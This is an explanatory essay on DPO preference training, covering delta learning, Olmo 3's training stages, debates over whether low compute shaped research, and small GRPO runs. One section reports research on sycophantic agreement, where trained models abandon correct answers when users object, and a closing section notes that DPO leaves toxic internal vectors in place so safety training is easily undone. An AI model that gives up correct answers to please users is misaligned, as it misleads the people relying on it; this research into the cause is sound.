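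A typical paper on a DPO variant starts with an SFT model, runs one round of preference training and reports the result. Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and LFM2 followed DPO with reinforcement learning. Developers also differed in where they got the answers for preference training. Lambert says that including some answers from the model being trained helped Tülu 3, while Olmo 3 relied heavily on answers from other models and left most of the online learning to the final stage.

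### Delta learning

Tülu 3 used an expensive version of the UltraFeedback recipe. Strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answered 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers, and each preference pair combined the best answer with a lower-scoring one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000, according to Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they looked for a cheaper method and proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is better than its own.

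In their simplest experiment, the researchers counted bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per answer. They trained it on answers with only two or three, so direct imitation should have lowered the number.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

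SFT trained the model to copy the examples, whereas DPO trained it to treat more headings as better. After DPO, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, far beyond anything in the data. This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that the pairs contain no signal for when to stop adding headings.

Geng and colleagues next tested general ability. They removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. Training the same model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version raised its average by 0.4 points, and reversing the pairs lowered it by 0.7. These gains are small, but they came from answers no better than the model's own.

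The group then tried to match Tülu 3's preference training. They kept its prompts and SFT model but replaced the strong models with two small ones. They always chose the larger model's answer, so they didn't need a judge.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
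| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Much stronger models | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. The best small pair did as well as Tülu 3's data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's. Generating the answers took about 6% as much computation. When the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, 80.5% of its labels agreed with the rule of choosing the larger model's answer. The new labels gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also matched the original preference data when the researchers applied it to an older model, OLMo 2 7B.

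This result was useful for universities. Scaling up the earlier estimate of 45 GPU-hours for 60,000 pairs gives about 200 GPU-hours for 271,000 pairs, or two days on four GPUs. Delta learning also removed the $10,000 bill for scores and the need to run models with 70 billion parameters.

### When does the gap stop helping?

Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average gap in quality between the paired models with the results of training. A larger gap improved the results until it reached about 0.55 points, after which the scores levelled off. Tülu 3's data fitted the same pattern.

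The absolute quality of the answers still mattered. Answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the model in training, helped less than the size of their gap predicted. Two datasets paired excellent chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, and training on either left the model worse than before. The probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during these runs. The researchers suspect that the rejected answers were much better than the model's own, so DPO was training it to avoid good behaviour. Razin and colleagues' likelihood displacement can therefore matter in ordinary training data as well as in specially built examples.

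The paper also proves that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in a much simpler setting, where a model sorts points into two classes with a straight boundary. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on how closely that direction matches the correct one. The match, α, is 1 when it is perfect and 0 when the model does no better than guessing. The student's match is α₀, the stronger teacher's is α_c and the weaker teacher's is α_r.

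Preference training moves the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. The teachers' difference points in the correct direction by α_c − α_r, which is positive even if both teachers are poor. Training can improve the student if

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀N > 0

where N measures how far the errors left in the teachers' difference line up with the student's own errors. Suppose the teachers have α = 0.3 and 0.1, and the student is much better, with α = 0.6. The first term is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, so the student can improve as long as N is below about 0.21. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so N is usually close to zero.

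The gain depends on stopping training early enough, because a student that trains for too long starts to learn the teachers' errors. The proof uses a simplified loss and does not directly cover language models, but Olmo 3 also needed early stopping.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 came out about four months after the delta learning paper. Geng and Ivison, the paper's first two authors, were core contributors to it, so the idea moved quickly within one organisation. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and come in two main versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

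The team first updated the LLM-judged pipeline it had used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the answers. The resulting data was no better than the old OLMo 2 data, and sometimes worse. Ettinger and colleagues think the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. They then included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one. With these changes, the new data was clearly better than the old.

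For Instruct, the team combined about 125,000 judged pairs with 125,000 delta learning pairs, in which Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The team also added 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The two main sources improved different abilities, and the combination did better than either alone.

The judged pipeline wouldn't work for Think because too few open models showed their reasoning to form a varied pool. Think's pairs all came from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B in reasoning mode instead. The next table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter development version, averaged over ten benchmarks.

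| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 70.3 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Olmo 3 shows that a model can learn something useful through DPO from answers that are harmful to imitate. The team suggests that copying Qwen3 32B's answers made the model worse because it had already learned from better reasoning examples during SFT. This test differed from the one in the research paper because Qwen3 32B was much stronger than the model in training, so the result doesn't show that weak answers are enough at this level.

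### What did DPO add before reinforcement learning?

The team also tested whether the DPO stage was worth keeping. It ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, starting once from the SFT version and once from the DPO version.

| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 |

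The full sequence beat SFT and RLVR on eight of the ten benchmarks and trailed by half a point or less on the other two. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact gap is uncertain. DPO alone had a higher average than RLVR alone, though it lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 77.9 to 75.9. RLVR raised that score to over 82 from either starting point.

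DPO made a larger difference to Instruct. The table gives the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage.

| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| BigBenchHard, reasoning | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
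| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in reasoning, programming and chat. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, improved competition maths much more than DPO did, but it reversed some of the chat gain. A study that stopped after DPO would not have shown that loss, and a study that measured only chat would have shown no benefit from reinforcement learning.

The stages also needed very different amounts of hardware. Reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 8 multi-GPU machines for training and another 20 to generate answers. The model's reasoning traces averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting. DPO avoids this wait when it trains on stored pairs.

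### Problems outside the research setting

The delta learning paper studied preference training by itself. In *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides from July, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe what happened when it became one stage of training Olmo 3. Some problems came from details of the data that the research had not examined. Models trained on other models' answers introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The team filtered such claims out of the chosen answers but left them in the rejected answers, because a mistake there can still provide a useful contrast.

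Length was harder to control. Qwen3 32B writes longer answers than Qwen3 0.6B, and GPT judges tend to rate long answers higher, so both kinds of pair trained the model to write more. Geng and Lambert recall that development models scored better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in ordinary use, which they traced to this length bias. For chat and longer conversations, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This made the model more concise but lowered its scores on benchmarks that reward long answers, especially in maths.

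Adding more programming prompts unexpectedly made the model worse at programming. Ettinger and colleagues used the results of earlier tests to build nine mixtures of prompts by hand, then compared them with a nearly random sample. Scores for different skills peaked after different amounts of training and then fell, so the team also tuned the size of the dataset.

A better SFT model didn't necessarily become a better DPO model. In an example from Geng and Lambert, SFT model A scored below SFT model B, but far above it after both went through DPO. A team that picks the best model at each stage can therefore end up with a worse final model. To reduce this risk, the Olmo team ran reinforcement learning on two DPO versions of Instruct, one with the best benchmark average and one that scored slightly lower but gave better answers in informal tests.

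The team spent 10 to 20% of its compute on evaluation alone while developing the 7-billion-parameter recipe. Larger training runs failed for reasons unrelated to preference learning. Geng and Lambert list fixes to the communication between GPUs, how the software split the model across them, and details of the model's calculations. A developer has to solve these problems before the choice of loss matters, while a university group testing a new loss on eight GPUs may never meet them.

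### An unwanted difference

Another problem found after the release was sycophantic agreement, which means giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. Blank, Ying and colleagues measured it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026). They asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then responded with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not undo the increase.

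The delta learning pairs caused most of the increase in sycophancy. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did. Qwen3 32B, the source of the chosen answers, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time.

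The DPO formula explains how this can happen. If one model C writes every chosen answer and another model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the pairs is log(p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x)), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. Put this into the formula for the optimal policy, and the policy becomes proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · (p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x))^(1/β)

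With β = 0.1, if C is twice as likely as R to write an answer, the DPO optimum multiplies that answer's probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. Training usually stops long before this optimum, but it moves the model in that direction. DPO strengthens any consistent difference between the two sources, whether that is correct reasoning, longer answers or a tendency to give way. This helps explain why a preference for three headings over two led to 81 headings.

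Nobody could have found the problem by reading the data. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and the model didn't wrongly give in in any of them. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible hardly helped. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta learning pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the difference must be spread thinly over much of the data.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with different pairs of teachers. The ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the results. Larger models are often both more sycophantic and more capable, so this correlation may partly reflect the general gap in ability between the teachers. The comparison with Tülu 3 is more convincing. Its original judged pairs slightly reduced sycophancy, but new delta learning pairs for the same prompts more than doubled it.

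Six other losses, including KTO, ORPO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the chosen answers increased it less than half as much. The researchers suggest choosing two sources with similar rates of sycophancy, or letting a judge select answers from many models, though the second option brings back much of the cost that delta learning removed. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so larger models may behave differently.

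### A good model but not the best

In his lecture, Lambert says DPO rarely comes up at the frontier, even though it is simple and many good models have used it, because it leads to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works well in recipes like Olmo 3's, which combine data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner recipes. He says most large labs have enough engineers to use other methods that reach higher peak performance.

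Lambert calls these ideas hypotheses, and they are one researcher's view. His experience is with open models, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and he can't show what closed labs do.

Olmo 3 supports part of his view. DPO gave the model a better start, but further reinforcement learning kept improving it. The first 32-billion-parameter Think model was trained with 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The team later extended the run to 2,300 steps, and the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1. The team stopped because it ran out of compute, while the scores were still improving.

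The team's evidence for keeping DPO comes from 1,000 steps on the smaller model. A longer run might make the DPO stage unnecessary, or DPO's early advantage might last. Finding out would take another 2,300-step run on the large model, this time starting from SFT.

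## Did low cost redirect the field's attention?

Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO and no online reinforcement learning, but it kept a reward model. According to Interconnects, Meta ran six rounds of training and in each one used the reward model to pick the best of several new answers before training continued. A typical paper on a DPO variant uses one round, a fixed set of preference pairs and no reward model. An obvious explanation for the difference is that researchers studied the part of the process they could afford.

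### What the claim says

The claim that low cost redirected the field's attention assumes that researchers worked on offline losses because the experiments fit on their GPUs. It also includes the judgement that reward models, new human data and online training deserved more work than they got. Either could be true without the other. Researchers may have chosen a subject because it needed little compute and still picked the most useful one, or they may have neglected an important subject for reasons unrelated to compute.

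"Redirected" also implies that DPO researchers would otherwise have worked on other subjects in preference learning. Many of them were probably newcomers. Hao and colleagues found that papers on large pretrained models rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. If a student moved from machine translation to DPO, the number of people studying reward models stayed the same, though it would have grown if the student had chosen that subject instead.

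Four other explanations could account for the same surge. They overlap, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Groups with few GPUs favour offline losses more than others do, and take up other cheap subjects too | Small groups ignore subjects that are just as cheap |
| DPO worked | Well-equipped developers adopt it as well | Work on variants continues without better models |
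| The mathematics invited theory | Papers with proofs and small experiments, including some from rich laboratories | Few papers use the derivation |
| Public data and code | Uptake starts when a dataset or library appears | Uptake starts as soon as the method is published |
| Researchers follow success | Sudden moves after a famous model, whatever the method costs | Steady growth that no single model set off |

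There is some evidence for each rival explanation. Meta and Nvidia used DPO even though they had plenty of GPUs. Google DeepMind's IPO paper was mostly theory, so hardware had little to do with it. DPO needed as little compute in June 2023 as in November, but it became popular only after UltraFeedback and Zephyr appeared, which fits both the data explanation and the success explanation. The most direct test of the cost explanation would be to count preference-learning papers by subject and by the hardware each group had, but nobody has published such a count.

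### Do researchers choose projects by compute?

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States about what held their work back. The survey received 533 responses, 123 of them incomplete, and about two-thirds of those who finished it worked in academia. 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. About half said they would first hire people if their budget doubled, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute.

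The respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project because of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most demanding projects, though academics more often said their compute needs had grown faster than their access.

These answers fit poorly with the redirection claim, but another result in the survey gives it some support. 76% of respondents had at least "sometimes" revised a project because they lacked compute, and compute did not differ significantly from a shortage of researchers as a reason for revisions. Redirection would often involve revising a project rather than abandoning it, as when a student plans to compare reward models under PPO but compares DPO losses instead.

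The main survey went out in June 2022, before ChatGPT and almost a year before DPO. It covered computer vision and robotics as well as language. Gelles and colleagues found that the respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about having too little in future. Language-model research moved many people towards heavier compute use, so a survey of preference-learning researchers in 2024 might have given a different result.

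Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics in 2024 and found more frustration. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower, and most would have run experiments that needed more compute if they had the hardware. They also write that academic groups "often opt out" of controlled experiments that involve pretraining. Their example is CLIP, a model that links images and text. Researchers first credited CLIP's gains to its contrastive loss, and controlled experiments showed about three years later that the loss deserved less credit. The later studies of DPO variants had a similar outcome, but preference training needs far less compute than pretraining, so the comparison shows only that skipping experiments can leave a field with the wrong explanation.

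A survey of rejected and revised projects can't count the ones that people never considered. For example, a PhD student with four GPUs may learn within a few months what fits on them and stop thinking of projects that need more.

Chen and colleagues found higher GPU capacity in published papers on language-model agents, code models and language modelling than in those on syntax or sentiment. Researchers may choose subjects that suit their machines or find machines that suit their subjects, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Working on a subject that needs less compute doesn't seem to reduce recognition much, however. After adjustment for topic, year and venue, ten times the GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations.

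### What open research lacked in 2024

In *Life after DPO*, a May 2024 lecture at Stanford, Lambert said DPO had made alignment research much easier to enter. He also said open groups still lacked the resources to do RLHF as industry did, and his example was human data rather than GPUs.

The three subjects in the redirection claim have different costs, and only one of them depends mainly on compute.

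Collecting new human preference data takes money and organisation. Lambert called open research "severely limited on experimentation" because it relied on three main preference datasets: Anthropic's dialogue data, UltraFeedback and Nectar. OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations written and rated by people, came out in April 2023, a month before DPO. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to it, supplying 461,292 quality ratings, and a year later Lambert knew of no other open human dataset of that size. Even if PPO had been free to run, a university lab could not have produced a second OpenAssistant. DPO didn't create the shortage of human data, but it may have made the shortage easier to tolerate, because UltraFeedback was good enough to publish with.

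Low compute requirements make DPO's popularity easier to explain than the lack of attention to reward models. Training a reward model takes about as much compute as a DPO run, since it learns from the same preference pairs with a similar loss. If compute had determined what people studied, reward models should have been nearly as popular as DPO. Yet in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, published in Interconnects in early 2024, Lambert could list only about ten public reward models that ran, not counting DPO models. He expected that some people who trained models on preferences every day "won't even know what a reward model is".

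In March 2024 Lambert and his colleagues released RewardBench, a benchmark that checks, without reinforcement learning, whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Most of the top models scored 60 to 70% at first. A few months later, Lambert reported in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that 100 models had been evaluated on RewardBench and that the best exceeded 90%. Groups could now train a reward model, score it and compare the result with other people's, although GPUs had not become cheaper in those months.

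The cost of reinforcement learning may also have discouraged work on reward models, which are a cheap part of the same system. A reward model is of little use without the expensive training that follows, so a lab that couldn't run PPO had little reason to build one. RewardBench gave such labs another reason, but it did not establish whether reward models with high scores led to better models after training.

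Both compute and software held back online training. In mid-2024 Lambert wrote on Interconnects that prominent colleagues considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF "largely broken". His own group had plenty of Google hardware but still needed what he jokingly called "a few short grad student weeks" to get PPO working, and he added in a footnote that it had not been easy. The group's PPO models then beat DPO by only about a point, although people in industry had privately told him to expect "well more than 5%". The private figures may have come from easier tests, or people in industry may have known something that the open groups didn't, but a university with four GPUs couldn't find out which.

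Still, researchers did study online training. Five groups compared it with offline training in the spring of 2024, within a year of the DPO paper. Lambert complained that academia had mostly had a "taste" of online training, while industry collected new data in rounds and trained online. He also wrote that everyone recommended online DPO but that it had not yet produced meaningfully better open models. More work on it might have changed that, as Meta's 2025 results suggest, but researchers looking at the open models in mid-2024 could reasonably have stayed with offline data.

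Much of this account comes from Lambert alone. As a creator of RewardBench, he had an interest in people believing that reward models needed attention.

### New losses were easy to publish

Researchers also had a reason unrelated to GPUs to prefer new losses. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified, 47.4% mainly proposed algorithms and 31.7% were empirical studies. Only 1.5% were about toolkits, the kind of work that would have repaired the broken software. Reported GPU counts did not differ significantly between these types of paper. The comparison is rough because few papers report GPU counts, but it provides no evidence that researchers chose algorithms because other kinds of work needed more hardware.

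Peer review probably pushed in the same direction. Hao and colleagues cite an analysis of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in which scores mainly followed qualities such as perceived novelty and clarity. A new loss with a name and a derivation looks novel at once, while a careful comparison of PPO and DPO can take months and end with the answer people already expected. In December 2023, Lambert listed open questions about DPO on Interconnects and wrote that testing them is "compute-heavy but doesn't require particularly new insights". Both the compute required and the lack of novelty made such experiments unattractive to a small lab.

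In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) suggest that when promotion depends on grants, academics may pursue what is fundable rather than what they think is most important. The paper is an opinion piece with no data on research topics, and Allen and Taufer call for surveys to test their concerns.

Critics of the variants were usually mild. In the same 2023 post, Lambert judged the small changes to DPO "less important than data and experiments", though he allowed that they might matter more later. By 2026 he was blunter, saying in his lecture on DPO that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, but that "many papers continued to make minor algorithmic tweaks."

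The surge also had defenders. A few weeks after the December 2023 NeurIPS conference, AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng wrote a letter to his readers about DPO, titled *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*. He treats the DPO paper as proof that universities can still do leading work on language models, because "deep thinking with only modest computational resources can carry you far." Ng was praising the original derivation, and his argument doesn't automatically extend to later modifications of DPO, but it does explain why the subject appealed to researchers who had ideas but few GPUs.

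Lambert offered a different defence on Interconnects in 2024. He wrote that progress in a new academic field tends to feel "horizontal and expansive, rather than forward" because many people are making their first contribution. On this view, the many similar papers are partly a side effect of training new researchers. This defence works best for a first paper, and it doesn't excuse an experienced group that publishes another loss function without tuning the baseline. In the same post, Lambert called for deeper work on fewer algorithms and datasets.

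### Small reinforcement learning runs in 2025

If cost was keeping university groups on offline losses, cheaper online training should have drawn them away. Something close to this happened in 2025, when many groups began running reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems with GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used to train its reasoning model R1.

GRPO replaces PPO's value model with a comparison inside a group of answers to one problem. If a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, the advantage of answer i, with reward r_i, is

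A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more probable. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A small lab therefore needs problems that its model can solve only some of the time.

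Because a program checks the answers, no reward model is needed, and the policy and reference model take up as much memory as they do with DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters that is 27 GB, which fits on one A6000 with room for activations. The checker also removes the need to buy preference labels, and it gives no reward for a wrong number stated confidently. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* adds that maths and code give unambiguous rewards.

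Three 2025 papers with university authors trained models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. *Tina*, by Wang, Asilis and colleagues at the University of Southern California, trained LoRA weights for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, by Dang and Ngo, used a model of the same size. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a collaboration that included the National University of Singapore, trained a 7-billion-parameter model.

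| Work | Model size | GPUs | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tina* | 1.5 billion, with LoRA | 2 L40S | $9 for the best model, including evaluation |
| Dang and Ngo | 1.5 billion | 4 A40 | Under 24 hours, $42 |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | 7 billion | 8 A100 | 27 hours |

All three runs used between one and eight GPUs, the range in Khandelwal's survey. The usual project probably used more, because these are successful runs from papers that advertised their low cost. The prices also leave out failed attempts. The first two runs started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. Much of the expensive work was therefore done before the university started paying, just as much of the cost of Zephyr's data had already been paid when UltraFeedback was built.

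The episode fits the cost explanation well. Once groups could run online training on their own machines, many did, and they chose the version that needed neither a value model nor human labels.

The renewed interest in reinforcement learning also fits imitation. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the RLHF Book's lecture calls it "the catalyst". R1-Zero, a companion model, had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone, without SFT, which gave researchers a striking result to reproduce. Interest had begun to return earlier. In a conversation with the researcher Finbarr Timbers on Interconnects, Lambert said that people had been "more bullish on reinforcement learning again" since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that PPO versus DPO was now a lower priority. OpenAI had published no recipe for o1, so people became interested in reinforcement learning because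 it had worked, not because they had been given a low-cost method.

The timing of GRPO's adoption is also hard to explain by low cost alone. DeepSeek published the algorithm in February 2024, in its DeepSeekMath paper, and programs could already check maths answers. A lab could have combined the two almost a year before R1. A few did similar work, but the rush came after R1. By then, better small models had appeared, including Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and software for fast generation had improved, so GRPO may have been less affordable in early 2024 than its memory use suggests. R1's release also gave labs an example to copy and small models to start from.

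Reinforcement learning still took more compute than DPO in 2025. The 7-billion-parameter run in the table took 216 GPU-hours, almost five times the 45 estimated for a DPO run on 60,000 pairs. DPO's compute requirements had not risen, so researchers who switched were using more compute to work on a more exciting subject. Their compute budgets seem to have limited what they could try, and success elsewhere seems to have helped them choose among the remaining options.

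One could separate the two explanations by comparing when different groups took up reinforcement learning. If cost was decisive, groups with many GPUs should have started during 2024, and small groups only once cheap recipes arrived. If imitation was decisive, both should have started in the months after R1's release. The three small runs in the table can't distinguish between these explanations because they all came after that release.

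The test is also partial because the 2025 work brought many people back to online training but avoided the other two neglected subjects. Small labs took up the part of reinforcement learning that needed no new human data. A checker for maths answers can't judge whether advice is kind or an essay is dull. Learning such preferences still requires people, or a model trained to stand in for them.

### What the surge produced

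DPO let more people run preference experiments and repeat them when something went wrong. Lambert credits it with having "catalyzed an entire academic movement". Some of that movement's results also helped people with far more compute. Geng and colleagues' work on weak answers went into Olmo 3 within months, according to Geng and Lambert.

Researchers also showed that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer, that it makes answers longer, and that a fixed dataset leaves parts of the model's behaviour unchecked. Some of these lessons apply beyond the offline setting, since Ivison and colleagues found that the best datasets for DPO were also the best for PPO. DPO research therefore contributed something to the neglected subjects, even reward models, because a DPO model can be used as a reward model and RewardBench included many DPO models.

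DPO also gave researchers a simple way to study what preference training changes inside a model. The reference model and the trained policy have the same architecture, and every difference between their weights comes from training on a known set of preference pairs. Andrew Lee, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues used this comparison in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) to study how DPO makes a model less toxic.

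The researchers worked with GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. By the earlier memory calculation, running DPO on it needs about 6.4 GB, less than an ordinary gaming card holds. They first looked for toxicity in the original model by training a simple classifier to detect it from the model's internal state, then searching the model's layers for vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's. When active, each of these vectors made insults and obscenities more likely as the next word.

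The team then trained the model with DPO on pairs in which the chosen continuation was harmless and the rejected one toxic. The model produced much less toxic text afterwards, but the toxic vectors were still there, almost unchanged. DPO had made small changes across many layers, which together moved the model's internal state away from the region where those vectors become active.

Lee, Bai and colleagues confirmed this by reversing the effect. When they strengthened the weights that switch on a few of the toxic vectors, the model became toxic again without further training. This could explain why safety training can be easy to undo, since the unwanted ability is still in the model and a small change can bring it back.

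The study tested only toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, so larger chat models may work differently. It also doesn't show whether PPO would have left the same vectors in place. To find out, a lab would need to train a second model online with PPO from the same starting point, which even a university could afford at 355 million parameters.
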